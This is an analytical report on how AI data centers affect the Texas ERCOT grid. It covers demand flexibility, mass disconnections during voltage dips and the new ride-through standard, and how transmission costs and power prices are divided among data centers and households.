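Across all the areas, the cuts lasted an average of 1.7 to 2.5 hours. In nearly 90% of the hours with a cut, at least half of the new load could keep running. Accepting these cuts would be a small sacrifice for a data center that would otherwise wait years to connect.

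Norris and colleagues' figures for ERCOT are probably optimistic, because they leave out the limits of power lines and the time that plants need to start up. The study also compared total demand with peak demand, but the tightest hour in Texas now comes after sunset. A data center could fit under the 5 p.m. peak and still leave the grid short of power at 9 p.m. Sites that opened after the study may also have used some of the spare capacity already.

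Even taken at face value, 10 GW is half of the 20 GW that large projects would add by 2032 in the low case, and less than a sixth of the full 65 GW. Norris and colleagues claimed only that flexibility could speed up connections and reduce how much Texas and other places have to build, not that it could replace new power plants.

### What large users did in 2026

Many large users reduce their power use on summer afternoons when they expect demand to reach its monthly peak, because this lowers their transmission charges. Grid Status found that demand in the early afternoon of 22 July 2026 was high enough to outweigh any such cuts. In the week after the record, demand forecasts rose closer to the peak. Grid Status attributed this partly to continuing heat and partly to large users being less concerned with cutting their use, since July's peak seemed settled and power was still cheap.

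Large users may well have relaxed their cutbacks, though Grid Status inferred this from statewide figures, not from meters at individual sites. If they did, they were responding to a charge that did not match the grid's needs very well. Demand peaked before 6 p.m. and net load around 8 p.m., so a company could cut its use to avoid the charge and be back at full power when the grid was under more strain.

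July was also an easy test, because ERCOT never had to ask anyone to cut their use. Winter Storm Fern in January was a harder one, and data centers accounted for only 170 MW of the roughly 9 GW that large customers cut. Texas had fewer big AI sites then, which partly explains the small share. Still, the 9 GW total is a poor guide to how much AI data centers will cut in the next storm.

### A 20% cut for 50 hours a year

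The table shows a hypothetical case in which all 65 GW of large projects open, run at full power, and agree to cut their use by 20% for 50 hours a year. It also shows the more likely range of 20 to 35 GW.

| New demand (GW) | Power freed (GW) | Still drawn from the grid (GW) | Energy given up in a year (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 13 | 52 | 650 |
| 35 | 7 | 28 | 350 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 200 |

The sites would lose 0.11% of their yearly energy, equivalent to shutting down completely for about ten hours. In the 65 GW case, this would free power equal to most of the gas capacity Texas can expect to add by 2032.

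Having data centers cut their use could also be much cheaper than building plants to cover the same few hours. At $194 per kilowatt a year, 13 GW of new peaker plants would cost about $2.5 billion annually. At the assumed $900 per megawatt-hour, 650 GWh of lost computing would cost about $0.6 billion. The plants would be cheaper only if the lost work were worth more than about $3,900 per megawatt-hour. Work for paying users might be worth that much, but training runs that can wait a few hours probably are not.

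On a summer night in the 35 GW case, a gap of 80 to 130 GWh would remain over ten dark hours after counting new gas plants. The cut would free 7 GW all night, covering 70 GWh of the gap, and batteries with signed agreements would supply another 51 GWh. The total of 121 GWh is close to the top of the range. Texas could do this on five nights a year before using up the 50 hours.

A long freeze is different. If the state were 20 GW short for three days, it would lack 1,440 GWh. The full 13 GW cut would still leave it 7 GW short for the first 50 hours, and then 20 GW short for the last 22. Over the three days, data centers would have covered 45% of the missing energy and used up their entire allowance for the year. (A shortage of 5 GW for two days would be within reach, so the size of the storm matters as much as its length.)

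Backup generators could extend the cut, but only while sites can get fuel. Trucks may struggle to deliver diesel to hundreds of sites at once on icy roads. In a storm like Uri, the compulsory cuts in Senate Bill 6 matter far more than any 20% agreement, because a data center that is fully off adds nothing to the shortage. But Texas would have to be willing to keep it off for days, disrupting any hospitals, banks and businesses that had come to depend on its computers.

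### When many sites disconnect at once

Data centers can help ERCOT by cutting a gigawatt of demand with 30 minutes' warning, but not by dropping it in a fraction of a second, because the power plants supplying it are still running. The excess generation pushes the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Generators may then shut off to protect themselves, and if too many do, the grid will have too little power.

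Data centers usually disconnect suddenly because of a voltage dip. When lightning strikes a transmission line or equipment fails, the voltage nearby drops until protective switches isolate the fault. Computers are sensitive to such dips, so data centers have equipment that moves them to backup power within milliseconds, as Webb (2026) explained in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. This is sensible for one building, but the same dip affects every site near the fault, and they may all disconnect at the same moment.

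ERCOT has watched this happen repeatedly, mostly on a modest scale:

| Event | Demand lost | Sites involved |
|---|---|---|
| West Texas, 7 December 2022 | 1,560 MW | About 370 sites, with oil and gas the largest group |
| West Texas, 2023 | 177 MW, along with 246 MW of solar output | Six large sites |
| Texas, November 2023 to November 2024 | More than 100 MW in each of 19 events | Crypto mines |
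| Virginia, July 2024 | About 1,500 MW | Data centers |
| PJM grid, 2026 | About 3,000 MW | Data centers |

The December 2022 event pushed the grid's frequency up to 60.235 hertz, which took more than 12 minutes to recover, according to ERCOT (2025). Plants producing 112 MW tripped. A later Reuters account in the Miami Herald, *Texas grid flags risks as data centers, crypto sites fail voltage tests*, put the lost demand at nearly 1,700 MW, about 5% of the total at the time. Oil and gas sites made up about 420 MW of that loss and ten large computing sites about 162 MW, although the event is sometimes cited as a data center problem.

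ERCOT (2024) found that the 19 later events all involved crypto mines. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, added in *Engaging with Large Loads* that ERCOT had not yet seen a large traditional data center disconnect because of a voltage dip. That had apparently changed by mid-2026. Jeff Billo of ERCOT said that both data centers and miners had tripped during "normal faults", according to E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers*.

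Evidence from the eastern United States leaves little doubt that data centers can disconnect suddenly on a large scale. In Virginia in 2024, one line fault led to losses at 60 connection points served by 25 substations (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*). Two years later, PJM lost about 3 GW in seconds, roughly twice as much as in 2024 (Savalia, 2026, *3 GW Off PJM, Again*). *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) places that loss in Virginia too. Peak demand in Texas is roughly half of PJM's, so a 3 GW loss would be a much bigger shock there.

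### The four groups that could trip too much at once

ERCOT calculates that Texas can lose at most 3,200 MW of demand at once before the grid's frequency becomes unstable. In May 2026 it published simulations of faults at 147 places on the grid, with about 20 GW of large sites drawing their full approved power. These included eight sites, totaling about 3.9 GW, whose owners hoped to switch them on before July.

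Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, identified four groups of sites that could each exceed the limit:

| Group | Approved capacity (MW) | Demand that one fault could trip (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, mainly North Central Texas | 6,684 | 5,957 |
| 2, North Central Texas | 6,510 | 5,791 |
| 3, mainly West and Far West Texas | 5,760 | 5,438 |
| 4, mainly West and Far West Texas | 6,141 | 5,914 |

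ERCOT's monthly overview said the groups could "collectively" trip more than 3,200 MW, which understates the problem, since any one of the four could trip at least 1.7 times that amount. The four totals should not be added together, because some sites must belong to more than one group. The groups' approved capacities add up to about 25 GW, more than the whole study contained.

The groups disconnected only in a simulation, although Reuters wrote that they had "abruptly disconnected" during a test. In reality, each group was running below 3,200 MW, and all the large sites approved to draw power together used at most 4.4 GW in July. The danger will come as sites already approved grow to full size.

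If a group gets too close, ERCOT can limit how much its members use. In *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), ERCOT promises to give as much warning as possible first. Holding a group to 3,200 MW of demand at risk would mean running it at a little over half of its approved size. The limit could be tighter, because a fault can also cut off a site that would otherwise have stayed connected. Under ERCOT's preliminary method, if a fault would take out the line to a 900 MW site, the vulnerable sites around it could use only a combined 2,300 MW. These limits could constrain owners more lastingly than anything in Senate Bill 6, since they would apply on ordinary days as well as in emergencies.

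### The ride-through standard

The lasting solution is for data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. The PUC approved ERCOT's requirements for large computing sites on 9 July 2026, by five votes to none, and they took effect on 1 August. The main voltage requirements in the rule that ERCOT published are:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Shortest time a site must ride through |
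|---|---|
| 110% to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may reduce its use during a deep voltage dip, but it must return to at least 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. It may also switch briefly to backup power when voltage falls below 80%, provided it returns faster, within half a second. Sites must stay on indefinitely at frequencies between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, a range that includes the 60.235 hertz reached in December 2022.

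A site that fails has 90 days to find out why, another 90 to submit a plan and normally 180 more to carry it out, almost a year in all. If the site poses an imminent risk, ERCOT can disconnect it until the owner proves that it complies.

The standard has a large gap because it exempts older projects. Sites that were running or had approval to start by 14 November 2025 are exempt, as are many that had signed agreements, paid for their connections and completed their studies by then. In slides from June, ERCOT (2026) acknowledged that this excludes most existing computing sites and most of those due soon. None of the sites in the four groups meets the voltage requirements. An exempt site loses its exemption if it later makes a large enough change, and ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) warns that exempt sites may have to cut their use at times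 to protect the grid. For the next few years, then, ERCOT will rely mainly on operating limits, rather than the standard, to manage the risk of sudden disconnections.

### Industry objections

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, accepted that sites should respond better to disturbances but wanted more engineering work before ERCOT imposed requirements. "There are multiple viable ways to address voltage ride-through," it wrote in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026). It asked ERCOT to exempt projects signed as late as January 2027, then later proposed a June 2026 cutoff. Google supported its March comments. A later cutoff would have helped developers who had already ordered equipment, but would also have let others rush to sign agreements after seeing the proposed rule, adding to the groups that worry ERCOT.

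Jessi Goostree of the Texas Blockchain Council, which represents crypto companies, told Webb that compliance would cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. Goostree said ERCOT should have studied whether new power lines and generators could solve the problem instead. Compliance would add at most 2.5% to the cost of an AI data center built for $40 million per megawatt. The percentage would be much higher for crypto mines, which cost far less to build and tripped most often.

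Equipment sellers are more optimistic. The chief executive of ON.energy, which makes backup systems designed to ride through disturbances, wrote in November that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to open (Cooper, 2026, *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*). The company profits from strict rules, but working sites would be good evidence against the claim that compliance takes years of redesign.

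The legal objection may last longest. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers, a group of large manufacturers and other users, argues that ERCOT has no authority to set equipment standards for retail customers. R. Floyd Walker of the PUC's staff compared the rule to a code for home wiring, which affects homeowners without regulating them. The group's lawyer, Katie Coleman, told Webb that its members would plan to sue if they faced similar requirements. Such requirements could come fairly soon, since ERCOT has said it intends to propose ride-through rules for other kinds of large sites.

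National requirements are also coming. On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC, which sets reliability standards nationally, including in Texas, to file standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. NERC submitted a proposal in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). The order lets NERC decide which sites must register. If NERC includes sites that Texas exempted, their owners may have to upgrade them. Wilson and colleagues put the maximum penalty for a violation at nearly $1.6 million a day.

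## Who pays for new power lines and scarcer power

Data centers can raise household bills by pushing up the wholesale price of power when supply is tight and by leading utilities to build power lines whose cost all customers share. The PUC has proposed making new large customers pay much more toward the lines. The proposal would not limit increases in power prices, which could cost households more than the lines.

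### Wholesale prices in 2026

Prices in the first five months of 2026 show little sign that data centers had started raising bills. The table shows average demand and real-time prices from Potomac Economics, which monitors the market for the PUC.

| Month | Demand in 2025 (GW) | Demand in 2026 (GW) | Price per MWh in 2025 | Price per MWh in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 54.4 | 53.5 | $36.49 | $57.48 |
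| February | 51.6 | 49.3 | $43.40 | $21.58 |
| March | 46.7 | 51.1 | $30.17 | $25.41 |
| April | 50.7 | 52.6 | $34.90 | $39.49 |
| May | 55.4 | 56.3 | $39.97 | $28.66 |

So far, weather has affected Texas power prices much more than data centers have. In January, Texans used slightly less power than a year earlier, but the average real-time price rose by more than half and the day-ahead price went from $35 to $95, mostly because of Winter Storm Fern. From March to May, they used 4.7% more power than a year earlier, and the average price was 12% lower.

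Gas prices also affect bills, because gas plants often set the price of power. Each extra dollar per MMBtu of gas adds roughly $6 to $9 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, depending on the plant. For a household using 12 MWh a year (1,000 kilowatt-hours a month), that eventually adds $70 to $110 a year. Gas became much more expensive in 2025, so part of any recent rise in bills is due to gas rather than data centers. At the federal forecast of about $3.60 per MMBtu for 2026, a peaker plant costs about $35 per megawatt-hour to run. The average power price from March to May was about $31 per megawatt-hour, which suggests that customers were paying for fuel and very little for scarcity.

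That could change quickly once data centers use up the spare supply. A new combined-cycle gas plant needs an average price of about $54, $17 above the 2025 average. At that price, the same household would pay about $200 more a year. Short price spikes can be just as expensive. Twenty hours at the $5,000 cap would add about $400 to the wholesale cost of serving a home that draws 4 kilowatts (kW), the Tribune's rule of thumb for peak hours. A household on a fixed-price plan would not pay this immediately, but its retailer would probably charge more at renewal.

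Congested power lines also raise prices, because ERCOT has to run more expensive plants closer to customers. Ramanan Krishnamoorti of the University of Houston told ABC13 Houston to expect more congestion as demand grows. Congestion cost about $1 billion in the real-time market from January to May 2026. Potomac Economics ranked the limit on power leaving West Texas as the most expensive bottleneck. New lines could lower congestion costs, but customers have to pay for them.

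### How four summer peaks divide the cost of power lines

Customers across the ERCOT grid share the cost of transmission lines, even lines hundreds of miles away. Under a method called "four coincident peaks" (4CP), ERCOT measures demand when it peaks in each month from June through September, and each local utility pays according to its average share of those four peaks. NRG (2025) explained in comments to the PUC that investor-owned utilities use the same peaks to divide their share of the cost among types of customers, and that households then pay by the kilowatt-hour, while sites connected directly to transmission lines pay according to their own demand at the four peaks.

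A large site can therefore avoid most of the charge by cutting its use for a few short periods, but a household can't. According to REPAIR, a group of retail power companies, the charge in January 2026 for a large site served by Oncor, the Dallas-area utility, was $68,550 a year per megawatt. REPAIR put the equivalent figure for household demand at about $94 per megawatt.

A data center that normally uses 500 MW would pay $34.3 million for transmission the following year if it ran at full power through all four peaks. If it predicted the peaks and dropped to 100 MW during each one, it would pay $6.9 million, even though it used the lines at full power for almost the whole year.

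The utilities still have to collect the same total, so other customers pay the missing $27.4 million. Demand at the four peaks of 2025 averaged about 80.8 GW, so each year the shift adds about $340 per megawatt, or $1.40 for a home drawing 4 kW. But 20 GW of data centers doing the same would avoid about $1.1 billion a year in charges at the January rate.

NRG told the PUC that the 4CP method "unfairly advantages larger consumers". NRG owns power plants and also sells power to households, so it would gain from lower household charges, but the arithmetic supports its claim. The best defense of 4CP is that utilities build lines for the busiest hours, so a factory that stays off the grid in those hours reduces the need for lines. This defense applies much better to the grid as a whole than to the lines near a data center, because a line to a 500 MW site has to carry 500 MW whenever the site is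 running, even if the site shuts down on four summer afternoons.

### What the PUC has proposed instead

Senate Bill 6 required the PUC to review whether this method still assigns costs appropriately by 31 December 2026. The PUC's staff opened the review in August 2025, according to K&L Gates' *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026). *Texas regulators pitch grid cost revamp for data centers* (Webb, 2026) reported that the staff outlined a minimum charge for certain large users in May 2026.

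On 9 July the Public Utility Commission of Texas issued a full proposal, *Proposal for Publication* (2026), that would replace the four summer peaks with the peaks of all twelve months, each measured over 30 minutes. The monthly peaks of 2025 averaged about 74.5 GW, so the charge would have to be about $74,400 per megawatt to collect the same total. A data center drawing 500 MW at every peak would pay $37.2 million, about 9% more than under the four-peak method (4CP). Customers who use most of their power in summer would pay a smaller share.

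The minimum bill is a much bigger change for new data centers. Each would pay for at least its contracted peak demand, the amount of power it has told its utility it wants. Payments would start when the grid could deliver the power, whether or not the site had opened, and continue for at least 20 years. The example data center would owe $37.2 million a year whether it drew 500 MW, 100 MW or nothing.

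The minimum bill would stop the shift of costs in the example, but it would also remove a reason to cut power use at peak times. Such cuts now lower peak demand by about 3 GW. New data centers could not reduce their transmission bills by making them, and older industrial sites would have to predict twelve peaks instead of four. The loss of these cuts may matter only modestly, since 4CP rewards them in the late afternoon and the grid now needs them more after sunset. The twelve peaks would also include winter ones, when a cut can be very useful.

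The PUC asked whether the minimum bill should depend partly on how much power a site uses at the monthly peaks. That would keep some of the reward for cutting use but still allow some of the cost shifting. It also asked whether the minimum should fall over the 20 years, and whether data centers and crypto mines should have their own rates. Comments closed on 11 August, and the PUC expected to finish the rule by December, according to BTW Media.

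### The new 765-kilovolt lines

The decision matters more now because Texas is planning its first 765-kilovolt lines, which can carry far more power than its existing ones. Three would serve the Permian Basin, at a cost of about $14 billion including local upgrades, and two more would run between the state's North and South zones, according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2026). ERCOT's 2025 estimates total about $33 billion: $17.2 billion for the five lines, $4.7 billion for local upgrades in the Permian and $11 billion for related upgrades elsewhere. Customers will pay much more than that over the decades, because their charges also cover interest, utilities' profits, maintenance and taxes.

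Data centers are only part of the reason for the lines. Oil companies in the Permian are replacing engines with electric equipment, and other industries there are growing too. Billing data centers for the whole program would therefore overcharge them. But the foundation also considers what happens if the expected demand doesn't arrive, and much of that demand would come from data centers.

Landowners have slowed the program. On 17 June the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) voted 5–0 to pause its review of the first of five lines then going through hearings, according to *Texas slows electric transmission review process* (Webb, 2026). The PUC has approved applications for two lines, Dinosaur and Drill Hole, according to San Saba News' *PUC Approves Dinosaur and Drill Hole 765kV CCN Applications*. Gleeson wanted Oncor to avoid cutting properties in half where it reasonably could, and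 proposed letting it move a line if every affected landowner agreed and the change didn't raise the cost unreasonably. For the Permian lines, a PUC rule requires the utilities to pay for an outside monitor to watch for rising costs and delays.

### What data centers pay directly, and what happens if they never open

Under the July proposal, a large customer would pay the full cost, in cash, of the lines and substation work that connect it to the grid. Its utility could not pass those costs on to anyone else.

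The PUC had not decided who should pay for upgrades farther away. *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?* (Masum, 2026) calls this the big question that the proposal leaves unanswered. A study such as Batch Zero may find that a new data center needs a stronger line 100 miles from the site. Under the draft definition, that line is part of the shared grid, so everyone pays for it. The PUC asked whether to count it as a connection cost when a particular customer needs it. That would protect households better, but it is hard to apply fairly when one line serves six data centers, an oil field and a growing suburb. The minimum bill is a cruder solution. It makes each site pay a full share of all the lines, so no one has to decide which customer made each line necessary.

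A customer that signs an agreement and never opens would still owe 20 years of minimum payments, but these would be hard to collect if the company failed. The example data center would owe about $744 million over 20 years, but Batch Zero requires only $25 million in security from a studied project of that size, enough to cover about eight months of payments. After that, the cost would fall on other customers unless another large site took over the capacity.

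Under the July terms, developers who withdrew earlier would have lost much of their security. Masum reports that the utility would deduct what it had already spent, then return a fifth of the remainder and use the rest to hold down transmission rates. The energy writer Arushi Sharma Frank reports that Gleeson asked about a company that put up about $50 million for a gigawatt and then dropped out. PUC staff answered that the nonrefundable share would apply only to the capacity ERCOT had allocated. If ERCOT had allocated 300 MW, for example, the share would apply to $15 million of the $50 million.

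The PUC then softened the terms in the connection standards it adopted on 18 September, dropping the proposed nonrefundable fee and giving developers more time to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). Developers pay a flat $100,000 to start a study (Novaknown, *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid*, 2026). A project can fall up to 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the security and returns the rest.

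The dropped fee would have raised $25 million from a 500 MW site, and the July proposal would have used such fees to lower everyone's transmission charges. The longer deadline also lets a stalled project hold capacity that another customer could use and pay for. A reasonable argument for the softer terms is that large projects often run late for reasons outside their developers' control, such as a missing transformer. Such delays make the minimum bill more important, because it would charge a late project for the capacity it was holding.

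Customers of city utilities and electric cooperatives are at particular risk of having to cover large customers' transmission charges. Under the July proposal, ERCOT would calculate those utilities' demand as if each large customer were using at least its full contracted amount, and the owners of the transmission lines would charge the utilities on that basis. But the detailed payment terms for customers apply only to investor-owned utilities. A small cooperative would have to write its own contract to recover the money from a data center, and its members would pay if that contract was weak.

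### Whether growth raises or lowers household bills

Krishnamoorti expects consumers to pay part of the cost of expanding the grid to meet doubled or tripled demand, because he doubts that data centers and other large users can cover all of it. The opposing argument is that most of the grid's costs are fixed, so each new customer reduces what the others pay.

The best recent US evidence supports the second argument for 2019 to 2024. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, compared retail electricity prices across states and found that prices generally fell after inflation in the states where demand grew fastest and tended to rise where demand shrank. But many grids had spare capacity in those years, so they could serve new customers without building much. Texas in 2030 may have little spare capacity and many new lines to pay for. The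 study also looked at average prices, which can fall while households pay more.

This is a rough estimate of how many customers Texas would need to share the cost of new power lines. At the January rate, customers pay about $5.5 billion a year for transmission on 80.8 GW of demand. The estimate assumes that the $33 billion program raises that annual total by 10% of the program's cost, or $3.3 billion, and that nothing else changes. The last column shows the cost for a home that draws 4 kW when demand peaks.

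| Case | Demand sharing the cost (GW) | Transmission cost per home per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, before the new lines | 80.8 | $274 |
| New lines, no new large customers | 80.8 | $437 |
| New lines, 35 GW of new customers that avoid 80% of the charge | 87.8 | $403 |
| New lines, 20 GW of new customers paying in full | 100.8 | $351 |
| New lines, 35 GW of new customers paying in full | 115.8 | $305 |
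| New lines, 65 GW of new customers paying in full | 145.8 | $243 |

Households' transmission charges would fall only if new customers pay for about 48 GW or more, which is above the 20 to 35 GW that large projects seem likely to add to peak demand by 2032. But the July proposal would base the minimum bill on how much power customers contract for, and data centers have tended to use about half of what they request. Contracts for 65 GW could therefore lower everyone else's charges even if the sites drew only 32 GW. Under 4CP, the same sites could pay for far less. The calculation leaves out growth in ordinary demand, which would reduce households' charges, and the other lines ERCOT is reviewing, which would add to them.

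If 35 GW of data centers paid their full share of transmission costs, a household would pay about $31 a year more for transmission than it does now, while higher power prices could add $200 a year. If new power plants arrive too slowly, households could therefore be worse off even with data centers paying their full share of the lines.

One option is to make the data center's owner pay. In El Paso, which is outside the ERCOT grid, the PUC approved a $500 million gas plant for a Meta data center on the condition that Meta pay all its costs (Walton, 2026, *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric’s $500M gas plant*). The plant is due to start in 2027, separate from the grid, though it could connect later. The regulators also asked lawmakers to address costs.

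The PUC could set that condition because El Paso Electric is a regulated utility that builds its own plants. In ERCOT, where competing companies own the plants, the closest equivalent is a long-term contract between a data center and a new plant, such as the 15-year one NRG announced in August. Such a contract protects households from higher prices only if the plant would not otherwise have been built and opens about when the data center does.
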